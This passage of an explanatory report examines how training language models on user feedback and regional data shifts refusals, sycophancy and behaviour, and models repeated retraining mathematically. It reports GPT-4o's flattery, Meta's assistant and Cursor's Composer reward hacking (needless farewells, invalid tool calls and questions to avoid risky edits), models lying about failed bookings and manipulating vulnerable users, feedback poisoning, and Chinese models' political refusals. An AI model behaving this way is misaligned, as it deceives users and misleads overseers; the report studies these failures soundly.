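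Fine-tuning did make the model give more unsafe answers, but automatic tests exaggerate the increase. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers without knowing which version of the model had written them. All three found more unsafe answers after fine-tuning, but the increase was only about 40% to 75% as large as the classifier's. One of the researchers, also reading blind, found no clear increase. The classifier also flagged more of the model's answers to harmless Korean questions after fine-tuning.

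*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) partly explains the spread between languages, because models seem to use much the same internal signal to refuse in all of them. This shared signal doesn't explain why Tiny Aya got worse in Korean but not in English.

A large company probably wouldn't retrain a model in quite this way, because the examples were synthetic or translated and contained no refusals, which a developer can easily add. When Nikkumbh and colleagues mixed in five copies of 47 of the model's own refusals, the Korean rate fell to about 6%, close to where it had started. But the model then refused about 15% of harmless English requests, up from 9.6% originally. The 47 refusals were also responses to prompts from the same collection as the test prompts, which probably made the repair look more effective than it would be in practice.

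The experiments suggest that a developer launching in Ethiopia could weaken a model's refusals by training it only on harmless Amharic data, such as recipes and homework. They don't show how much of that effect would remain in a much larger model with safety examples in every round of training.

### Languages in which models refuse less

Some models refuse less often in another language than in English, even before anyone retrains them on data from its speakers. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four open models on the same 100 prompts in English and Somali. Llama-3.1-8B refused all of them in English and 7% in Somali. Gemma-2-9B had the smallest gap, refusing 100% in English and 60% in Somali.

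These are small models from 2024, and newer ones do better, at least in widely spoken languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports safe responses to 97.84% of dangerous requests, with minimal differences between seven languages, which include Arabic, Hindi and Korean but not Somali or Amharic.

Unnecessary refusals have also become rarer. GPT-4o declined 2.0% of the medical questions in *HealMed* (2026) in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, but none in English. GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% across all nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash declined none.

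If a model still refuses less often in some languages than in others, a launch in a new country can change its overall refusal rate without changing the model. For example, if a tenth of the dangerous requests sent to Llama-3.1-8B started coming from Somali speakers, its refusal rate on dangerous requests would fall from 100% to about 91%. A developer would have to compare refusal rates within each language over time to distinguish this from a change in the model.

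### Chinese models abroad

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the four models from China refused between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%, while the other five refused less than 3% of the time. Models refused somewhat less in English, but the prompt's language mattered much less than the model's origin, so a user abroad who writes in English still encounters the restrictions.

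In a newer paper, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote lawful, nonviolent political requests in English and varied only the place names and the word for the government. The table shows how often the models refused.

| Setting of the request | Four Chinese models | Four US models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| A fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

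Kimi, one of the Chinese models, gave a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused when the city was Chinese. The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to organise people, compared with 32.6% of requests to express an opinion, and the difference held even when the activity supported the government.

In Chinese, the same models often steered the user towards official channels or hedged until the answer was useless, instead of refusing openly. Such replies made up 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English, so an audit that counted only open refusals would miss many of them.

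The latest Chinese models still show the pattern. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless prompts but only 18% of prompts critical of China. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the critical prompts (83%) than with the harmless ones (70%).

The restrictions seldom matter in ordinary office work. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) counted 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts by Chinese models to answer questions about companies. Fifteen came from three DeepSeek models, which each declined the same five questions about the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping.

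It's unclear how much of this behavior is in the models themselves. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's unusual answers about China disappeared in the version that Amazon hosts, which suggests that DeepSeek's own service caused them. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which R1's refusals persisted across languages and passed to models trained on its outputs. People who copy a model also copy any refusals stored in its weights, but not a filter that the company runs separately. Later fine-tuning can erode only the refusals in the weights.

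### Users, developers or governments?

China's 2023 rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to pass a security assessment before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had completed the mandatory registration, according to CEIAS, a research institute. Pan and Xu also quote the regulator's account of a 2025 campaign in which companies strengthened their filters and BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources. This account is the most direct evidence that a government's demands have changed models' responses. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in their study from before the rules took effect, also had the lowest refusal rate of the four, though a single model is weak evidence.

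Training data could partly explain why the US models in Liu and colleagues' experiment refused requests about China but almost none about anywhere else. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found signs of Chinese state media in the training data of several American models, including GPT-4o, which could reproduce some of its distinctive phrases. Such text might make a model cautious about China without any order from a regulator.

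There is no good evidence that Chinese users caused the refusals. Pan and Xu argue that market demand was not the cause, since the gap between Chinese and other models shrinks on less sensitive topics. This does less to rule out user ratings as the cause, because people could reward caution only on political topics. Still, given how much people elsewhere dislike refusals, it would be surprising if Chinese users had asked for so many.

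Developers also change refusals on their own initiative. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to tracking refusals over time. In summer 2025, the researchers repeatedly asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social and political topics. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would.

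They also found changes that nobody had announced. GPT-4.1 began to refuse much more text about Israel in August. In early September, GPT-5 started refusing text about abortion medication, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who mail the pills. The timing suggests a link but doesn't show that the bill was the reason. Such a sudden change on one topic looks more like a new rule or filter than the gradual effect of user feedback, though outsiders can't check.

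The evidence for legal pressure comes from real products, mostly in one country, while the evidence for pressure from ratings comes from experiments and from users' reactions to individual replies. In a new market, the two pressures could also interact. If a government requires a filter, the filter's refusals end up in the chat logs, and the developer later trains a model to imitate those logs, users in other countries could start to receive the same refusals. Nobody has tested this, but the models that Bhatia and colleagues trained on WildChat picked up an older assistant's neutrality in much the same way.

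## What has training on user feedback done to language models so far?

Developers who trained their models on user feedback mostly got more of the reactions they wanted, but the models also picked up unplanned habits. ChatGPT began to flatter people, a version of Meta's assistant said goodbye too often, and Cursor's coding model learned to avoid work it might get wrong. None of these companies has published a comparison between countries, so their experience is evidence of how quickly feedback can change a model, but not of what feedback from Ethiopia or Brazil would change.

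### ChatGPT becomes a flatterer

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement.

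OpenAI trains its updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

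Even a lightly weighted signal can have this effect when the main signal scores two answers almost equally. In an invented example, the main signal scores a frank answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while users rate the flattering one 1 point higher. If the developer adds the ratings with weight w, the frank answer leads by 0.2 − w, so the flattering answer scores higher once w is above 0.2. OpenAI hasn't said what weights it used.

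The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to some users and compares their behaviour with that of the rest. The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it also counted thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it had liked it.

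Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone called the new version too sycophantic. It says managers approved the version because people in the A/B test came back more often. In both accounts, OpenAI gave good user metrics more weight than its staff's judgement.

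By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not working as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder reported that the previous version also had problems with sycophancy.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also said no single default could suit ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users across every culture. OpenAI said it was looking for ways to collect broader feedback that would reflect different cultural values. It did not say whether users in some countries had rewarded the flattery more than users in others had.

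The episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, since OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Models can also become sycophantic without any thumbs-up data. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compared 13 open models from different stages of training. Models fresh from pretraining already deferred to claims in the prompt but rarely dropped an answer because the user objected to it. Every model with later training dropped answers when users objected.

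*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how flaws in people's ratings can lead training to favour agreement over accuracy. It proposes a correction that would keep the model as close as possible to what training would normally produce, without letting it become more sycophantic than it was before that training. When OpenAI withdrew its update, Fortune (2025) reported that experts considered sycophancy an industry-wide problem with no easy fix.

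Fixing sycophancy could also make it harder for a model to learn from users like Hanna. When she objects to the blunt draft of her letter and the assistant rewrites it, the assistant gives in to an objection, as a sycophantic model does when someone disputes a correct date. But Hanna knows more than the model about how to address her uncle. A developer who trains a model to resist objections needs a way to tell the two cases apart.

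### Meta's trial with heart reactions

Meta ran a cleaner experiment than OpenAI's accidental one. Users of its assistant can put a heart on a reply, and about 0.1% of replies get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get hearts. They chose hearts partly because new users who sent more hearts were more likely to keep using the assistant.

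The team then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), and only the weight on hearts differed. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
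| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128. The 9.7% gain was barely statistically significant. A model trained on expert annotators' choices measured the loss in helpfulness, so users may not have noticed it.

Training the model to earn hearts from users also taught it to end conversations, a clear case of drift. Users often send a heart when a pleasant conversation ends, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. In one example, the model answered a greeting with a farewell. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the developer wanted.

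Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. A company can therefore predict users' reactions very well and still train a model to behave in a way that neither the company nor its users want.

Han and colleagues also found that the reward model sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores, because users rarely reacted to refusals with a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to protect refusals. Safety scores still fell in both versions trained on heart reactions.

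Most of the visible change was in tone. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. One reply from the model trained on hearts wished a grateful user "a blessed day", which is ordinary friendliness in some places but noticeably religious in others. If the model regularly gave such blessings, it would have acquired a new cultural default from a signal meant only to measure satisfaction.

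A heart may mean different things in different countries, and the experiment has no breakdown by country. If Brazilians mostly used hearts to say goodbye and Indians mostly used them to mark a correct answer, a model would learn different habits from each group's feedback, even if both groups wanted the same assistant.

### Cursor retrains on live use

Cursor's products learn from what programmers do with the model's work, which is usually a better guide to quality than a heart. Its Tab model suggests the next change to a piece of code, and the programmer can accept the suggestion or ignore it. In a simplified version of the reward described by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and silence earns nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

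$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should speak up only when p is above 25%. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step of training. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers presumably accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions.

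Under such a rule, the model will also make fewer suggestions to any recognisable group of users who accept suggestions less often. If it wrote poor code for programmers who comment in Amharic, it would learn to offer them fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate would rise.

Cursor now does something similar with Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs tests and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle has to be short because the method works best when the data comes from the same version that is being trained.

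In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the number of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error, but the results at least measure what people did with real work.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid being penalized. To do its job, it has to call tools, such as a command that opens a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call instead of penalizing it, so Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor stopped this by counting invalid calls as failures.

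Composer's other habit was asking needless questions. Part of its reward depended on the quality of its edits, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so it put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify. The habit was harder to recognise because a good assistant also asks when a request is ambiguous. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward.

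Both habits came from the way Cursor scored behaviour, and users hadn't asked for either. The same could happen after a launch abroad. For example, a flaw in the scoring could make an assistant more hesitant after it launched in Ethiopia, and its developer might wrongly attribute the change to Ethiopian manners.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking easier to catch, because people with work to finish complain when a model cheats, while a simulation just records a higher score. This is convincing for code, which has to run, but less so for advice, since many of ChatGPT's users rewarded its flattery.

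They also write that live training naturally supports specialisation, because it uses interactions "from specific populations, rather than generic benchmarks". They mean particular organisations and types of work, but a country's users are a population too. With a five-hour cycle, a model could start learning from a new market on the day that market opened. But a model shared by everybody would still adapt to the whole mix of users.

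### Different treatment for a vulnerable few

A model can also learn to treat some users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. They repeatedly collected ratings and retrained the model. Within a few rounds, the model told customers that failed bookings had gone through, agreed with extreme political opinions and encouraged people to use drugs.

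All the simulated users in those tests could be won over in this way, which is unrealistic, so the team ran the therapy conversations again with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The descriptions made these users seem gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others seem independent. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility, so other differences between the groups were enough for it to treat them differently.

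This kind of behaviour is hard to see in averages. If a model gives harmful advice in 90% of its chats with 2% of users, only 1.8% of all chats are affected. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as it had before training.

Williams and colleagues had limited success in preventing the problem. Adding safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the total, but it improved the test scores. Using an AI judge to remove bad conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking customers out of booking.

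The results depend on simulated users designed to be exploitable, and the models were small, although the harmful behaviour also appeared in a Gemma model with 27 billion weights. Later evidence from real products supports part of the finding. OpenAI and Meta both found that users' reactions can push a model towards pleasing people, but neither reported a model that singled out a particular group. The Decoder reports that The New York Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Those cases aren't evidence that ChatGPT had learned to recognise vulnerable users and treat them differently.

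The model needed only a hint about someone's personality to tell the groups apart. Language and place names are clearer clues, so a model trained on regional data could learn to give users in one small market worse advice than everyone else while its worldwide averages hardly changed.

### Polite thanks and hidden failures

Training on feedback can improve a model for a week but ruin it by the end of the month. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran small Qwen3 models through 127 simulated "lives" lasting up to a year. Each model worked on tasks by day and trained at night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes.

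Most of the models shopped in a simulated online store and started with a score of about 13 out of 100. When the judge was told whether each purchase was right, the score reached about 62 within a week, and the one model that ran for a year under this judge finished at 61. Other models judged their own work after reading the user's comments. Their average score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5.

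Kongsilp then gave the judging to a separate model that saw only the user's request and reaction. One version of this judge wrongly counted politeness as praise. In one case, the shopping model failed to buy a pair of loafers, the simulated customer thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave it full marks. Three of the five models trained with this judge learned from one to three such failures on their first night and never recovered.

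A later version of the judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It counted 1.0% of the cases where users complained politely or gave up as successes, down from 15.8%. After two weeks, four of the five models trained with it scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 scored by models trained on the true outcome. By day 60, their scores had dropped to between 9 and 22. They were learning from only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp didn't establish whether this caused the decline.

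Judges of this kind could be especially unreliable in a new market, where people may be quicker to thank an assistant for trying than the users whose chats the judge learned from. A larger judge isn't necessarily more reliable. Kongsilp used a 32-billion-parameter model to label reactions, and it labeled half of the politely unhappy ones as approval.

Even a perfect reading of the reaction doesn't help if the user doesn't know what happened. Kongsilp also tested the models in customer service, where the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking or order correctly. In about 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. Over 30 days, the success rate of the larger model (1.7 billion weights) fell from 23% to 4%. Hanna can tell whether a letter to her uncle sounds right, but her thumbs-up on an answer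 about medicine or tax law may be weak evidence that it is correct.

A model can also get worse when it learns only from real successes. In the customer service test, the larger model's overall success rate fell from 23% to 13% even when the judge knew the true outcome. About three quarters of the successes it learned from were on airline tasks, which were the easiest for the small models. It improved on those tasks and got worse on the others. An assistant that works better in English than in Amharic would similarly have more successes to learn from in English.

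The experiments used tiny models and simulated users, with only three to five runs for most conditions. The shopping models learned almost nothing except to complete a purchase instead of browsing until time ran out, and a subtler skill might improve or decay differently. The best-supported finding is about the first night. Of the 20 shopping models that learned through a separate judge, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or below after two weeks.

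### Ratings meant to mislead

Some users give false feedback on purpose. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that one ordinary user, with only prompts and ratings, could train a lasting falsehood into a model, which would then repeat it to other people. They used open models with seven billion weights. In one test, they trained a model on 2,000 examples, a tenth of them hostile. The share of false answers to multiple-choice questions about an invented animal rose from 5% to 65%, while general knowledge scores stayed about the same.

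The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. After training on up to 5,000 examples, it went back to what it had known before. With 10,000 examples, half of them hostile, 16% of its answers contained the false claim. Ratings were better at strengthening a bad habit the model already had, such as writing insecure code, than at teaching it a new fact. With DPO, the effect on multiple-choice questions was also much smaller, though Hillel and colleagues call it comparable. They didn't test a commercial service, which could limit or discard ratings from a single account.

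The number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share of the data. In a test with false financial news, the model gave the false answer 34% of the time before the attack. After the attack, it did so 73% of the time, even when the developer's data contained 100 ordinary examples for every hostile one. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback does little to counter the attack because it concerns other subjects.

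This fits how pooled votes work, since only ratings on the same subject are weighed against each other. A few hundred consistent ratings could therefore have a real effect on a subject that few people outside a country ask about. Those ratings might come from honest users or from an organised campaign, for instance about a local election, and the developer would have few other ratings on the subject to compare them with.

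Adding clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect on their own. The planted behaviour was answering in German. After the team mixed in 100,000 clean examples, the model did this in 72% of its replies to prompts with a certain feature, and never without that feature. In a test closer to a safety problem, clean data raised the share of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7%, again only in the matching context.

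The effect occurs only if the poisoned examples share an identifying feature that the clean ones lack, there are enough poisoned examples, and the clean ones are of a similar kind. When Clarke and colleagues used only general instruction data as the clean part of the German test, the effect disappeared. Their explanation is that training on the poisoned set alone doesn't link the behaviour to a particular feature, and the clean examples supply the necessary contrast. They tested two small language models and a simple image classifier, mostly with data they built for the purpose.

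A company that checks a batch of data by training on it separately could therefore miss its effect in the full mix. Chats from a new country also have identifying features, which the many similar chats from existing users lack. Nobody has tested whether ordinary regional data produces the same effect. If it does, a developer might train a model on the Ethiopian chats alone, see no change, add them to the full mix, and release an assistant that behaves differently only towards Ethiopians.

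## Where does a model end up if it is retrained again and again?

In the simplest theory of repeated retraining, a model eventually matches its users' own preferences, and the version it started from affects only how long that takes. A launch in a new country changes that endpoint, so the model drifts for several releases after the new users arrive. The prediction can fail if training exaggerates small majorities, or if people the model serves badly stop using it. The evidence consists of proofs and simulations, because nobody has published measurements that would test the theory on a commercial assistant.

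### A model that changes its own data

Performativity is the effect of a deployed model on the data its developer later trains on. If a bank's model predicts that a customer will default, the bank may charge that customer more interest, which makes default more likely. An assistant similarly affects its later training data if Ethiopian users get used to its blunt drafts and stop objecting to them.

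Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, a paper whose first version appeared in 2020, turned this idea into mathematics. They describe the model's influence with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that people would produce if the developer released a model with weights θ. Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data that the last one produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

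Here ℓ is the loss, a number for how badly a model does on an example z.

A model is stable if retraining it on the data it produces returns the same model. It is optimal if it does better on the data it produces than any other model would do on the data that model produced. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin that responds to forecasts. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by a fifth of a point. The stable forecast is 75%, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is 83%, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. An assistant that was optimal in this sense might have made its users easier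 to please without learning what they wanted.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the model's influence on the data is small relative to the curvature of the loss. Their theorem requires that:

- moving the weights by some distance moves the data by at most ε times that distance;
- the loss has a single lowest point and curves upwards everywhere by at least γ;
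- the slope of the loss changes smoothly, at a rate of at most L, as the data or the weights change.

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εL/γ. If this factor is below 1, retraining reaches the same stable model from any starting point. With a factor of 0.5, less than a thousandth of the original distance remains after ten releases.

Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Suppose users demand caution whenever an assistant answers fewer than half of their borderline requests cautiously, and demand none otherwise. A developer who retrains on the latest data will release a model that is always cautious, then one that never is, and keep alternating between the two. Retraining will never reach the model with the lowest loss, which is cautious half the time.

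Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the theorem's limits on the model's influence "patently false in practice". One reason is that people often act on thresholds. If a doctor treats every patient above a certain predicted risk, a tiny change in the prediction can change whether the doctor treats a patient. When the model's influence is strong, finding a single stable model can also be computationally intractable.

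A developer can avoid both problems by releasing several models and assigning one to each user at random. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, showed that a stable mixture of models can always be reached for suitable losses, however the models affect the data. Their newer method needs far fewer releases, but the number still grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, which makes the guarantee useless for a language model with eight billion weights.

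### Settling on a poor solution

Retraining can also converge and still leave users badly off. In *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, Kabra and Patel (2024) study a model with a single number, θ. For example, let θ be how blunt an assistant's letters are. Each user has an ideal level of bluntness. A blunter model raises the average ideal by μ for each unit of θ and increases the spread of ideals by σ.

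Retraining finds the average ideal and stops there. Kabra and Patel show that the resulting error is

$$\text{error at the stable point} = \text{lowest possible error} \times \left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{(1-\mu)^2}\right)$$

If μ and σ are both 0.5, the error is twice what it needs to be, even though the model's influence is weak enough for the 2020 theorem to guarantee convergence. A less blunt model would have made users agree more, but the developer can't learn this from a single release's data. They would have to try different levels of bluntness and compare how people reacted.

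### The stable signal

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, replaces the assumption of weak influence with a different one. Part of users' feedback, the stable signal, doesn't depend on the model they were using, and the rest echoes the current model. The time people spend watching a video, for instance, depends on its quality and on how prominently the platform displays it. In the simplest version, each new model is

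$$x_{t+1} = a\,s + b\,x_t$$

where x is the model's behaviour, s is the stable signal, a is the signal's strength and b is the strength of the feedback. If b is between −1 and 1, the model converges to as/(1 − b) from any starting point.

In this invented example, x is the share of borderline requests, such as questions about mixing medicines, that an assistant answers cautiously, with a = 0.4 and b = 0.6. The existing users' signal is stable at 0.8, and the assistant has settled at that value. The company then launches in a new country, where the signal is 0.4, and the new users soon supply half the data. Suppose training simply averages the two groups, although the mathematics of pooled votes shows that it often won't. The pooled signal is then 0.6, and the next release answers 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.72 of borderline requests cautiously. The table compares this result with no feedback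 and with stronger feedback, keeping a + b = 1.

| Release | No feedback (b = 0) | b = 0.6 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.672 | 0.762 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.643 | 0.746 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.626 | 0.731 |

All three models move toward 0.6. Strong feedback slows the drift but doesn't stop it. With b = 0.9, no release changes the share by more than two percentage points, so a developer who compared each version only with the last might never notice the total change of 20 points. The model gets halfway to 0.6 in about seven releases, which would take a day and a half on a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, or almost two years with one release a quarter.

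Feedback can also be negative, as when drivers crowd onto a road that an app predicts will be clear. If users reacted against the assistant's current level of caution, with b = −0.5 and a = 1.5, the releases would go 0.80, 0.50, 0.65, 0.575 and so on, crossing 0.6 each time.

In Hardt's theory, a launch doesn't change where the model ends up, however much it changes the mix of prompts, provided that every kind of prompt keeps appearing and people's feedback on each kind stays the same. The model learns the right answer to each prompt separately, so the number of people who ask affects only how much data there is. As with pooled votes, this holds only if the model can tell the two populations' prompts apart.

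Hardt concludes that retraining on clicks eventually settles on the quality of items, even if 90% of each click reflects how the platform ranked them. However, it recovers only the order of the items, not the absolute level of quality. This is reassuring for a video platform, which mainly needs to identify the better video, but less so for a measure like caution, where the level matters. If a were 0.3 instead of 0.4 in the example, the same users would end up with a model that was cautious 45% of the time instead of 60%.

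If b is 1 or more, the basic recursion does not converge. Hardt shows that a large enough penalty on the model's outputs makes it converge again, though to a different level. Anchoring an assistant to a reference model is a related technique.

### Reading the feedback strength from two updates

A developer can estimate b from three consecutive releases. In the example, the first update changed the share of cautious answers by −0.08 and the second by −0.048. If the signal is constant, each change is b times the one before it:

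$$b = \frac{x_{t+2} - x_{t+1}}{x_{t+1} - x_t} = \frac{-0.048}{-0.08} = 0.6$$

The signal then contributes 0.72 − 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.24, and the final level is 0.24/(1 − 0.6) = 0.6. After two updates, the developer could therefore predict this level and decide whether to accept it.

The calculation fails while the population is still changing. Suppose the new users supply a quarter of the data for the first update and half for the second, so that the pooled signal is 0.7 and then 0.6. The releases now go 0.80, 0.76, 0.696. The second change is 1.6 times the first, and the developer would conclude that b = 1.6 and that the model was running out of control. The real b is still 0.6, and the extra movement comes from the new arrivals:

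$$x_{t+2} - x_{t+1} = b\,(x_{t+1} - x_t) + a\,(s_{t+1} - s_t)$$

The same calculation can also underestimate the feedback. If the new users' share jumped to half and then fell to 40%, the calculation would give b = 0.4, which is too low. Three releases are too few to distinguish a changing signal from strong feedback.

Random error is a problem even with a constant population. If the developer tested each release in the original example on a separate sample of 1,000 borderline requests, the estimate of b would have a standard error of about 0.35. Using the same requests every time would help, but training also adds noise. Kabra and Patel show that a model trained on the same limited amount of new data each round keeps fluctuating, because each round's sampling error carries over into the next. With b = 0.6, the long-run fluctuation is 1.25 times the error from a single round, and with b =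 0.9 it is 2.3 times.

### Shift from outside

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, separate the shift that a model causes from the shift that would have happened anyway. They write the data at round t as a mixture:

$$D_t(\theta) = (1-u_t)\,D(\theta) + u_t\,P_t$$

D(θ) is the part of the data that responds to the model, P_t is the part that comes from outside, and u_t is the outside part's share. Launching in a new country changes P_t, which changes the stable model that retraining has to track.

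Outside data helps retraining settle if that data stays the same. When a share u of the training data comes from outside, each round multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − u)εL/γ, instead of εL/γ. If εL/γ is 1.5, retraining might never settle, but drawing half the data from a fixed outside source lowers the factor to 0.75, and retraining then settles. If the outside data keeps changing, Lee and Zrnic prove only a limit on the total extra loss, which grows with how far the stable model has moved.

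This was tested in a simulation based on credit records for 30,000 people. Some applicants adjusted their finances to get a better result from the model, and an outside group didn't. A larger share from the outside group made retraining work better when that group stayed the same, but worse when its average characteristics changed at random every round.

In the caution example, the first step, from 0.80 to 0.72, comes entirely from an outside change in the signal, because the model has not yet had time to influence anybody. The population is constant after that, so the later steps come from users reacting to a model that has already changed, though the launch is still the original cause. A developer who looked only for changes in the user base around the third release would find none and might blame something other than the launch.

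When the user base grows steadily, the model lags behind the signal. If new users lowered the signal by 0.02 with every release, a model with b = 0.6 would trail it by 0.05, and one with b = 0.9 would trail it by 0.20. After the growth stopped, the second model would still drift by another 0.20.

The two kinds of shift are not always easy to separate. The company decides when to launch in Ethiopia, but which Ethiopians sign up and stay depends partly on how well the assistant works for them.

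### Why old data slows the change

The recursion assumes that each model learns only from the latest data. Developers usually keep older data as well, and Hardt analyzes the case where every retraining uses the whole pool of old and new data. Suppose that in the caution example the pool at launch is as large as one round of new data. New chats then make up half of the pool in the first update, a third in the second and a quarter in the third. With b = 0.6, the values for successive releases are 0.80, 0.76, 0.739, 0.725 and 0.715. A developer who discarded old data would have reached 0.626 after the same four updates.

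With the full pool, the model still ends up at 0.6, but it gets there more and more slowly. The remaining distance shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−0.4), where t is the number of releases and 0.4 is the signal's share of each new batch, so covering three quarters of the distance takes about 40 releases. Without old data, the remaining distance shrinks by the same factor with each release, and three releases cover more than three quarters of it.

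A model can also stop changing before it reaches that point. Suppose the developer doubled the pool every round by adding text written by the model, while the independent part of the users' data stayed at 0.4 units a round. The share of cautious answers would level off at about 0.73, because the users' signal, though still present, would be too diluted to move the model any further.

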